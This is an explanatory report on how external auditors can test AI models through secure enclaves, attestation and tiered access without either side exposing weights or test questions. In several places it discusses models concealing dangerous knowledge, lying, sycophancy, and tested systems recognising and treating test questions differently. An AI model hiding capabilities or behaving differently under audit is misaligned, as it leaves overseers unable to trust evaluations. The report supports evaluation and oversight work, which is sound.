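# Privacy-Preserving Access for External Auditors of AI Models

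## What outside auditors need and what developers protect

An external audit of an AI model is a test of the model, or a check of its developer's claims about it, by a body outside the company. The developer owns the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Auditors include government institutes, nonprofits and paid testing firms. Many need more access than a chat window provides, and developers hesitate to grant it. Privacy-preserving access covers techniques that let an auditor get its answer while each side keeps its secrets. Some rely on special processors, others use cryptography, and a third group limits how much a finished result reveals.

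Suppose a government institute has written several hundred questions about making and spreading dangerous pathogens, and wants to test a model on them before the model is released. The institute also wants to read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, because the replies alone may not reveal whether the model lacks the information or leaves it out of its answers.

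*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what each side of an external audit has reason to hide. The developer's list starts with the weights, which for leading models then cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. A competitor could use a stolen copy commercially, and a hostile state or a criminal group could misuse it. Weights could be stolen even if the auditor is honest. Remote testing often sends login credentials over the internet, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker who broke into an auditor's network could use those credentials to steal weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour).

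The architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the model's layers, matters mainly to competitors. So does the inference code, the software that runs the model and controls how much extra computation to spend on an answer. An auditor who works for several companies could unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to the next. Conversation logs and sometimes training sets contain user data, and a leak would hurt users and could put the developer in breach of data-protection law. The institute needs to protect its questions, and the developer is the party most likely to see them.

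### Why the questions have to stay secret

Some of the institute's questions are dangerous to publish, but the more general reason for secrecy is contamination. If test questions find their way into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) adds a commercial motive, since a private audit firm could treat its questions as intellectual property.

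A developer that knows a test's method can spoil the test even if the questions stay hidden. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions case, in which software in certain cars recognised the official test from the steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform at other times. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

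Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner; *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> are the same sets with the roles exchanged. A mutual privacy problem exists when *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. In the biology audit, the activations clearly belong to the first overlap. The auditor's questions belong less clearly to the second, because Bucknall and colleagues concede that a developer has no real need to read them. The developer needs assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed bounds, and reading the questions is the easy way to get it. Other proof of good conduct might serve the developer just as well.

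### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, the institute can only send questions and read the replies. This lets it find harmful answers that its own questions happen to draw out.

Grey-box access also gives auditors some internal values, such as the activations of one layer or log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Log-probabilities give steadier estimates from fewer queries, and activations may show signs of concealment.

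White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. An auditor can use gradients to calculate inputs that defeat the safeguards, whereas a black-box tester has to guess them. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, a short round of further training that can bring back dangerous knowledge that safety training had only suppressed.

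*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more than query access. When it appeared, publicly known voluntary audits of leading models had involved little beyond queries. Its central argument is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none exists, and the space of possible inputs is too large to cover. A developer that knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. In addition, attackers had developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through white-box work on openly available models, then transferred those attacks to the closed ones.

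Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, to show what access to internals adds. Without that access, an auditor worried that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics can only collect conversations and look for slant. With the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do it, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. That inference depends on how well the auditor searched for a classifier, and they call interpretability methods imperfect.

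The same paper names two other forms of access. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any procedure on the model through an interface that never releases the weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor documents, source code, training data and the developer's test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. Queries work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks for the developer and show how the system behaves in practice. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since a necessary minimum can still be insufficient. Neither settles how much each extra layer of access improves an audit.

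Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much access it had to the model's internals.

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. The outputs already contain what this audit needs.
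- **Manipulated answers.** The probe had to notice when a developer reported the model's response to a different input. With bare predictions it did no better than a coin toss, whatever the number of queries. Each of three further levels of access (the raw score, the last hidden layer and the first) brought a clear gain.
- **Lies.** On four large language models, the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every layer beyond it added 0.01 or less.

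For the biology audit, the last result is encouraging because it suggests the institute could ask for access to only one layer. But probes that scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on averaged 0.67 on new types, and more access sometimes made this worse. A model that hides its knowledge of pathogens may well be doing something the institute's probe wasn't trained on. The experiments also leave out gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, where Casper and colleagues expected much of the benefit of white-box access, so they narrow the 2024 argument but don't refute it.

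### Access also means information and time

Access to every activation is of limited use to an auditor who has only three days to study them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) therefore describes access along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before.

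| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Black-box queries, also to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Log-probabilities, control of sampling, fine-tuning on the auditor's data, responses of the safety filters | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the auditor defines, full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics covered in training, safeguards in place, assertions about internal tests | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed account of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
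| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the result |

The paper that defines the levels suggests that they match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but notes that the code can be read in other ways. The boundaries between kinds of access are also debatable. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning among the white-box techniques, while Charnock and colleagues place it at the grey-box level unless the auditor also defines the training objective. The biology audit is hard to classify because reading some activations counts as grey-box access in the taxonomy, but the levels include activations only at AL3. If one layer does carry most of the signal for lie detection, a level between AL2 and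 AL3 would be useful.

Practice fell furthest short on time. The code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, auditors can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely build new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access makes up for some of the lost time, since log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an auditor needs, but one dimension of access cannot fully replace another. An auditor who has the whole training set but can only send queries to the model may still miss a backdoor.

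### An interface, a contract and a promise

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outsiders' grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside auditor that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still found that most outside evaluations tested versions of a model through an interface on the developer's servers.

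According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Under the sample contract clauses, the outputs of unreleased models are OpenAI's confidential information. Some assessors received model versions with fewer safeguards or could read the model's written reasoning.

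Auditors rely on a developer's promise to protect their questions. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed", and told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that this was available on request if technically feasible, which it was not for some models before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, answered that it would ask evaluators whether it could keep records. Eligible OpenAI API customers can also have zero data retention, which means the company keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Anthropic, by contrast, requires 30 days' retention from business customers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Neither customer policy is about auditors, but the difference gives an auditor good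 reason to ask what a developer will keep.

An auditor has no obvious way to check the promise. Bucknall and colleagues make the same complaint about most proposals for deeper access, including the safeguards in Casper and colleagues' paper. These proposals keep the weights on the developer's servers, so the test questions have to go there too. Working at the developer's offices does not solve this if the questions still run on the developer's machines.

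### Five separate guarantees

"Private" and "secure" are too vague to compare such arrangements. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a better vocabulary. People who hand over a copy of some information lose control of it, and they often can't share one fact without revealing others. For example, a driver's licence shown to prove age also reveals an address. A trusted go-between solves both problems, but somebody then has to watch the go-between. The paper uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements in which the right people learn the right information and can use it only as agreed. Structured transparency has five components, which the paper illustrates with a letter.

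| Guarantee | In a letter | In the biology audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input privacy | The envelope | The developer cannot read the questions, and the institute cannot read the weights, while the test runs |
| Output privacy | What the writer leaves out | Nobody can work back from the results to the weights, the questions or a user's data |
| Input verification | The signature | The institute knows that it is testing the model the developer named |
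| Output verification | The wax seal | Both sides know that the agreed test produced the reported score |
| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the test or reuse the material alone |

A technique can provide one of these guarantees but not another. Suppose the test runs inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave provides input privacy by hiding the questions and the weights during the run. But if the institute then receives a full set of activations and gradients, it may be able to reconstruct parts of the model from them, which would violate output privacy. Releasing only a total score would fix that, but it would not show that the developer had loaded the model it intends to sell.

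Anthropic and the UK institute rehearsed an audit of this kind, using a public model and public biology questions in place of secret ones. According to Beers and Toner, the enclave hid the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute, and it issued certificates showing that only code approved by both had run. But Anthropic could read that code, and the institute could see the model's architecture. Protection against a developer swapping the audited model for another was planned for later versions.

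### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Three standard tools of cryptography recur in almost every technique for closing these gaps.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a different one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. A developer could publish the hash of its weights on the day of the audit, and anyone who later received the file could check that it was the same. The hash does not show which file a remote server is running. It also does not hide a text that outsiders can guess, since they can hash their guesses until one matches. Designers therefore usually add a long random number to the text before hashing it.

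A public-key signature uses a pair of matching numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a given file, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file's contents are true.

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of the right key can read it. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the system for the biology rehearsal, explains how an enclave combines these tools. The manufacturer burns a private key into the chip, so outsiders can encrypt data for that chip alone. The chip also reports a hash of the software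 it is running, which lets them check the program before they send anything. On an ordinary server, encryption protects the institute's questions in transit and on disk, but the server must decrypt them before the model can answer, and whoever runs the server can then read them.

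## How a secure enclave lets two parties share a computation

A secure enclave decrypts the institute's questions only inside its protected memory. The main versions for ordinary processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and programs. The cloud company still runs the hypervisor, the program that starts virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) assumes that the company may run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices or start the virtual machine with altered contents. AMD's design relies on the company only to keep the machine running.

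### From a secret in the chip to a released key

An AMD chip derives its private signing key from a secret burned into the chip and the version numbers of its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip). Updating the firmware therefore changes the key, so a chip running old firmware cannot be passed off as up to date.

The manufacturer also issues certificates, signed statements that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, Intel certifies a platform key, which certifies the key that signs reports. Every later step depends on these chains. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protection fails if the burned-in secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification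 keys.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new memory-encryption key for it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Circuits in the memory controller encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory and decrypt it when the enclave reads it back. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave encrypts any data it writes to disk.

Encrypted memory is no help if the wrong program is running inside it. The operator starts the virtual machine, and could start one that forwards every question to the developer. The chip therefore measures the software, which means that it computes a hash of what it loads. AMD's chips do this one page of memory at a time. Slightly simplified, the running value *LD* changes with each page:

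*LD* ← Hash(*LD* ‖ page ‖ metadata)

The sign ‖ means "joined to". Changing any page, or the order of the pages, changes the final value. Intel TDX stores one such value for the initial build and has four more registers to record what happens after launch. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), each new value in these registers is the SHA-384 hash of the old value joined to the new entry. Software can add an entry, but it has no practical way to restore an earlier value to hide what it loaded.

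Each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Together with the chip, these layers form the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A flaw in any layer can expose the questions or the weights. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) notes that enclaves the size of a virtual machine have a larger trusted computing base than Intel's older SGX enclaves, which protect only selected parts of an application. In return, an existing service can move into a virtual-machine enclave with few changes.

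The institute now asks for proof, a step called attestation. It sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip returns a signed report containing the measurements and the nonce. The nonce shows that the report is new. Without it, an operator could replay an old report from a legitimate enclave that has since shut down.

The operator could also pass on a fresh, genuine report from a legitimate enclave while receiving the institute's questions on a different machine. To prevent this, the enclave generates a key pair when it starts and has the chip include a hash of the public key in the report. AMD reserves 64 bytes of the report for such data. If the institute encrypts its questions with that key, only the enclave described in the report can decrypt them.

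Before sending anything, the institute checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, the nonce is its own, the firmware is recent enough and debugging is off. It also compares every measurement with the value it expects. The developer runs the same checks before it releases the key to its encrypted weights. If any check fails, neither side sends its secrets, so an operator who launches the enclave dishonestly gains nothing.

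### Adding the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, and a CPU enclave treats every attached device as untrusted. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the first generation of commercial GPUs to have its own enclave. NVIDIA has published few details of how the enclave works, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the design from patents and from the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

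The GPU has its own burned-in identity key and signs its own attestation report. At start-up, the driver inside the CPU enclave and a small processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys for the traffic between them. Because the GPU still cannot read the enclave's private memory, the CPU encrypts each piece of data and puts it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

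The data sit in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this memory as well. But Yin and Wang, who tested Blackwell machines, describe the memory in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) as unencrypted and protected by a firewall that blocks outside access. The difference matters mainly if an attacker opens the GPU package and probes the memory directly. Gu and colleagues exclude that attack from their threat model, partly because it could destroy the chip.

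A model too large for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange partial results over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper GPUs send this traffic in plaintext, but Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. On the eight-GPU B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, the host's software sets up the switches between the GPUs, and attestation does not yet cover that software or the routing tables it writes. An institute testing a very large model would have to trust what the operator says about both.

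### Why a measurement needs a reproducible build

Suppose the developer builds the program for the enclave and publishes its hash. If the attestation report contains the same hash, the institute knows that the enclave is running that program, but the program may still copy every question to the developer. Reading the source code helps only if the running program was built from that source.

Ordinary build tools often add timestamps and other incidental details, so two builds of the same source can have different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. The institute can read the code, build it and calculate the expected measurement itself, or leave the work to someone it trusts. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

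*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, addresses the same problem from the builder's side. If one party builds the program alone, the others cannot rule out that the builder added something. Where a reproducible build is not available, the paper suggests using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or adopting a program that an independent party has built and vouched for. Both options require more trust in somebody's skill or honesty than a reproducible build does.

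Outsiders often cannot fully check the code that working systems run. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a private chat service on Microsoft's Azure cloud and published the measurement that users should expect, but they acknowledge that users must still trust Azure because the virtual machine runs closed-source code. In the Google pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, the operating system's source was open, but outsiders could not reproduce its builds, which took private signing keys as inputs.

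Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, because the chip's microcode and security firmware are closed. Trask and colleagues accept this because users already depend on the same manufacturer for the signature. They add that an operator can't use the firmware against one victim, since every customer gets the same firmware. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about a targeted attack, but it doesn't address the risk of an accidental flaw, which every customer would share.

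### From one customer to two

The enclave described so far protects one customer from a cloud company. In an audit, two customers share the enclave, and they also need protection from each other.

Trask and colleagues use a classic puzzle to show how two parties can share a computation in an enclave. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave running a short open-source program that accepts one number from each, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the code, check the attestation report against it and only then send their balances. Secure multi-party computation solves the same puzzle with cryptography alone, but it needs much more computation.

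In the biology audit, the developer's weights and the institute's questions replace the balances. Who rents the machine hardly matters, because the party that starts the enclave gains only the power to switch it off. The scheme does depend on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not work together against one of the users. That assumption needs more thought when the developer is also a cloud company. In Google's pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that signed and verified the attestation report.

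### When the code is secret too

The millionaires can read the whole program, but a developer's inference code may contain trade secrets, and the institute's scoring code may reveal its method. If each side had to approve a program it could not read, it would again have to rely on the other's promise about what the program does.

The solution in *Double Blind Evals* relies on the fact that secret programs are made of ordinary operations. Matrix multiplication is not secret, for example, though the order in which a model does its multiplications may be. The developer therefore shows most of its code and blacks out the sensitive passages. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages call only operations on an approved list. The list is drawn from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and excludes anything that could send data out of the enclave, so adding two arrays is allowed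 but starting a network server is not. The institute can then be confident that the hidden code will not leak its questions, even though it cannot tell what the code calculates. The institute may black out parts of its own code on similar terms.

Each side can first upload a mock model or a mock set of questions, so that the other can write code without seeing the real material. Both then upload the real versions, and the enclave sends each side the other's redacted code and the result of the check. The program runs only after both sides have approved it, and its output goes only to the recipients they agreed on.

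An approved list of operations restricts where data can go, but it gives much less assurance about what the hidden code does with the data. Code made entirely of permitted operations could still recognise a test question and treat it differently, or run a weaker model than the one on sale. Hidden code could in principle also leak the questions by encoding them in any detailed results the developer receives, so the two sides have to limit the output as well as the operations.

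The approach also requires inference code that uses only listed operations. Google's code for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite included proprietary operations that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so the evaluator accepted that some of the code was neither open to inspection nor on the list. Approved lists remain promising, but the pilot did not fully test them on a commercial model.

### Anthropic's design and OpenPcc

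A design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoids secret code by moving the secrets into data. The program inside the enclave is a generic loader that all parties may read and that can serve many models. The weights and architecture arrive as encrypted files. The enclave sends its attestation report to a key service, a program that holds the decryption key. If the report is valid, the service encrypts the key so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

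This works somewhat like an approved list, since an architecture file can specify only operations that the loader already contains. It also has a similar weakness, because a developer whose model relies on an unusual operation for speed would have to add it to the shared loader, where the other parties could read it, or run the model without it.

Much of the design's security depends on where the key service runs. A service built into the cloud is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could change its rules and release the key. The developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, but then has to build it securely and make sure it checks attestation reports correctly. A third option is to run the service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. This is the hardest option to engineer, and the two highest security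 levels in a RAND report on protecting weights effectively require it.

The Anthropic paper proposes a design for ordinary inference only. It does not cover fine-tuning, interpretability research or the links between GPUs. The design would suit the part of the biology audit in which the institute asks the model questions and scores its replies, but the institute also wants to read the model's activations, which the design does not cover.

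*OpenPcc* (2026) describes a working prototype with the narrower aim of hiding users' prompts from the company that runs the model. It combines an Intel TDX enclave with one H100. A service run by Intel checks the evidence from both chips and signs a single statement about them. Before sending an encrypted prompt, the user's software verifies the signature, compares the statement with its own policy and confirms that the statement covers the enclave's public key. After answering, the enclave deletes the prompt and the intermediate values the model stored while processing it, because other researchers have reconstructed prompts from such values.

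For auditors, the most useful principle in *OpenPcc* is that the company running a service should not also vouch for the hardware. Apple's Private Cloud Compute violates this principle, since Apple designs the chips, certifies them and runs the service. An institute has the same reason to be wary if a developer offers an audit of its model on chips that the developer designed.

Other parts of the prototype would need to change before an audit. Its policy accepts enclaves with outdated firmware, which an institute should reject if its test questions are dangerous. Its listed goals also don't include hiding the model's weights from the machine's operator. This is harmless when the developer operates the machine, but it rules out moving the model to a machine operated by a neutral third party.

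*OpenPcc* also rates its own design and six others on seven properties, but the ratings are unreliable. It gives its own design full marks, although its section on future work says that the prototype starts from an ordinary Debian image instead of a reproducible one, and that the relay meant to hide users' internet addresses does not exist yet. It gives Anthropic's design no credit for remote attestation, although the accompanying text says that the design includes it. The prototype is better evidence than the ratings. It shows that a small team can assemble the whole chain of checks from commercially available hardware, for a model that fits on one GPU.

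### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. On a B300, one of NVIDIA's fastest Blackwell GPUs, Yin and Wang measured a large matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from traffic between the CPU and the GPU, where the speed of a sustained copy to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

That slowdown matters most when the weights are loaded. A model with 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds to load with the standard software and about 8 seconds with a loader Yin and Wang wrote, which copies data through several secure channels at once. After that, the weights stay on the GPU, and little data has to move to or from it for each new word.

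The CPU must still send the GPU a command for each small function it runs, often more than a hundred for each step of text generation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential mode increased the time for each command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program with about 181 commands per step, this made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the sequence in advance so that a single command could replay it, the step took only 4% longer than without confidential mode.

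Waiting also slows the computation. Software normally copies each new word back to the CPU while preparing the next step. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that in confidential mode, the program that schedules the work can get stuck until the copy finishes, leaving the GPU idle. Adapted software moves the wait to a separate thread so that the scheduler can carry on.

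These repairs explain most of the variation in published figures. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* also reports the manufacturer's own measurements on a large model.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Cost of protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | About 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | Same model | About 3% less output |
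| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 1.0% to 7.5% less output, depending on load and prompt length |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 GPU | Qwen3.6 (27 billion) | 21% less output with default settings, 9% after changing one |
| Verma and Drean | B300 GPUs | Gemma 4 and Kimi K2.6 | About 1% longer per word at best with adapted software; 30% to over 100% with unadapted software |
| *OpenPcc* | 1 H100 GPU | Llama 3 (8 billion) | 3.8% slower generation, 6.7% longer wait for the first word (medians) |
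| Biderman and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU | Models of 3 and 32 billion | 22% and 0.3% fewer queries per second |

The Blackwell figures all come from companies that make or work with this technology. NVIDIA's headline claim is 98% of normal performance, which is close to the best case in its own table. The other three companies compared runs with protection on and off, and they also published results in which the technology looks slow. A loss of a few percent is therefore believable for adapted software, as is a loss of a third or more for some unadapted software.

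The two studies disagree about the main cause of the slowdown. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the number of commands multiplied by the extra time each took almost exactly matched the slowdown. Yin and Wang ruled out the commands in their test and traced nearly all the lost time to small copies, which took 44 times as long as usual. The tests used different models and GPUs, so both may be right. Faster chips do not solve the problem by themselves, because they speed up everything except the crossing. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell GPU and about 26% on the B300.

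Using several GPUs adds overhead from protecting the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10% to 18% in NVLink bandwidth, while small messages took about four times as long. Encryption may not be the main reason for the delays, since Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay per message on Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt NVLink. Using no more GPUs than the model needs can reduce the overhead. Asad and Grunseid's four-GPU set-up produced 94% as much output as the eight-GPU one, with about half the performance penalty.

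For the biology audit, a slowdown of a few percent over several hundred questions is negligible, and attestation adds two to six seconds at the start of a session. Fine-tuning slows down more. Training runs on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13% of their speed in Asad and Grunseid's tests and 18% to 32% in Verma and Drean's. Reading activations could also be slower than plain inference, because large amounts of data may have to leave the GPU at every step.

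### No noise in the result

An enclave runs the model's actual weights on the institute's actual questions without adding noise, so in principle the model gets the same score as it would in an unprotected test.

Small differences can still occur. Confidential mode blocks one way of sending data to several GPUs at once, and it disables the timers that some software uses to choose the fastest version of a calculation. The software may then add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits and occasionally a word in a reply. Changing the GPU or the software version can have the same effect. The quality of the audit may depend more on what the two sides agree to release. If the institute receives only a total score, it cannot reread the replies to check whether its automatic grader misjudged any of them.

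## Trials of enclaves on real AI models

Four trials between 2024 and 2026 ran a language model and an auditor's test, or a stand-in for one, inside an enclave. They differ in how much the auditor could see and in whether either side had real secrets to protect.

### The 2024 pilot: GPT-2 and five biology questions

OpenMined ran the first trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's secret test.

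*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a set-up with three systems. Anthropic's server held the model's weights and the institute's server held the test questions, each alongside an invented file in the same format. The third system was an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an H100 GPU. A researcher wrote the test code using the invented files and submitted it through PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for joint computations, with rules on the code's inputs, its outputs and how it could run. The servers sent the weights and questions to the enclave only after staff on both sides had read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and approved the run. The enclave returned the results to the researcher and shut down. The set-up hid the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute, but it did not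 hide the test code or the model's architecture.

With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. (Beers and Toner give a looser figure of "under two hours" for the run.) The pilot's own account gives no score, and five questions could hardly have produced a meaningful one. The pilot tested whether two organisations could jointly approve a computation on material that neither would show the other. They could, but the participants complained that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates.

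The pilot did not show that either organisation would trust an enclave with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes protecting real confidential assets as the central milestone that the 2024 work did not reach.

### Attestable Audits: linking the test to the model in use

The 2024 enclave could certify what it had run, but nothing connected the tested model to the one customers would later use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-stage protocol to make this connection.

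1. **Prepare (optional).** The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a smaller version by storing each weight with fewer bits, a process called quantisation. The enclave publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer encrypts the model for a fresh enclave, and the auditor encrypts its questions and test code for the same one. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which hostile code cannot interfere with the rest of the system, and releases a single overall result. A public log receives a signed statement that links this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
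3. **Use.** When the developer puts the model into service, an enclave checks its hash against the log and refuses to continue if they differ. Each user gets a signed statement with every answer, which ties the prompt and the answer to the audited model and its score.

If a developer serves customers from enclaves, the last stage would prevent it from passing one model off as another. The signed statement from the first stage shows that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike.

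The Cambridge team tested the audit on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, so there were no secret weights to protect. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, and had to compress the weights to 4 bits each to fit them in memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; a summarisation test; and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic replies. For comparison, the team ran the same compressed model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU. Speeds and costs are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

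| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower. It cost twice as much, mainly because Nitro requires renting a larger machine, part of which the enclave cannot use. The lack of a GPU slowed the model far more than the enclave did. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes almost three minutes.

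Schnabl and colleagues state in their introduction that inference in an enclave cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their table implies about 48 times. The 21.7 figure is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. They expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, because later measurements on such GPUs mostly found performance losses of a few percent with well-adapted software.

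The accuracy figures matter more for an auditor. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences among the three processor set-ups to randomness in the model's choice of words, so there is no sign that the enclave changed the result. But the enclave's limited memory forced them to test a compressed model with a shorter context, which scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the GPU version. Leaving out replies that the scoring code could not read raised the enclave's figure to 57.4%. A score that is too low would be dangerous in the biology audit, because the institute could underestimate what a model knows about pathogens.

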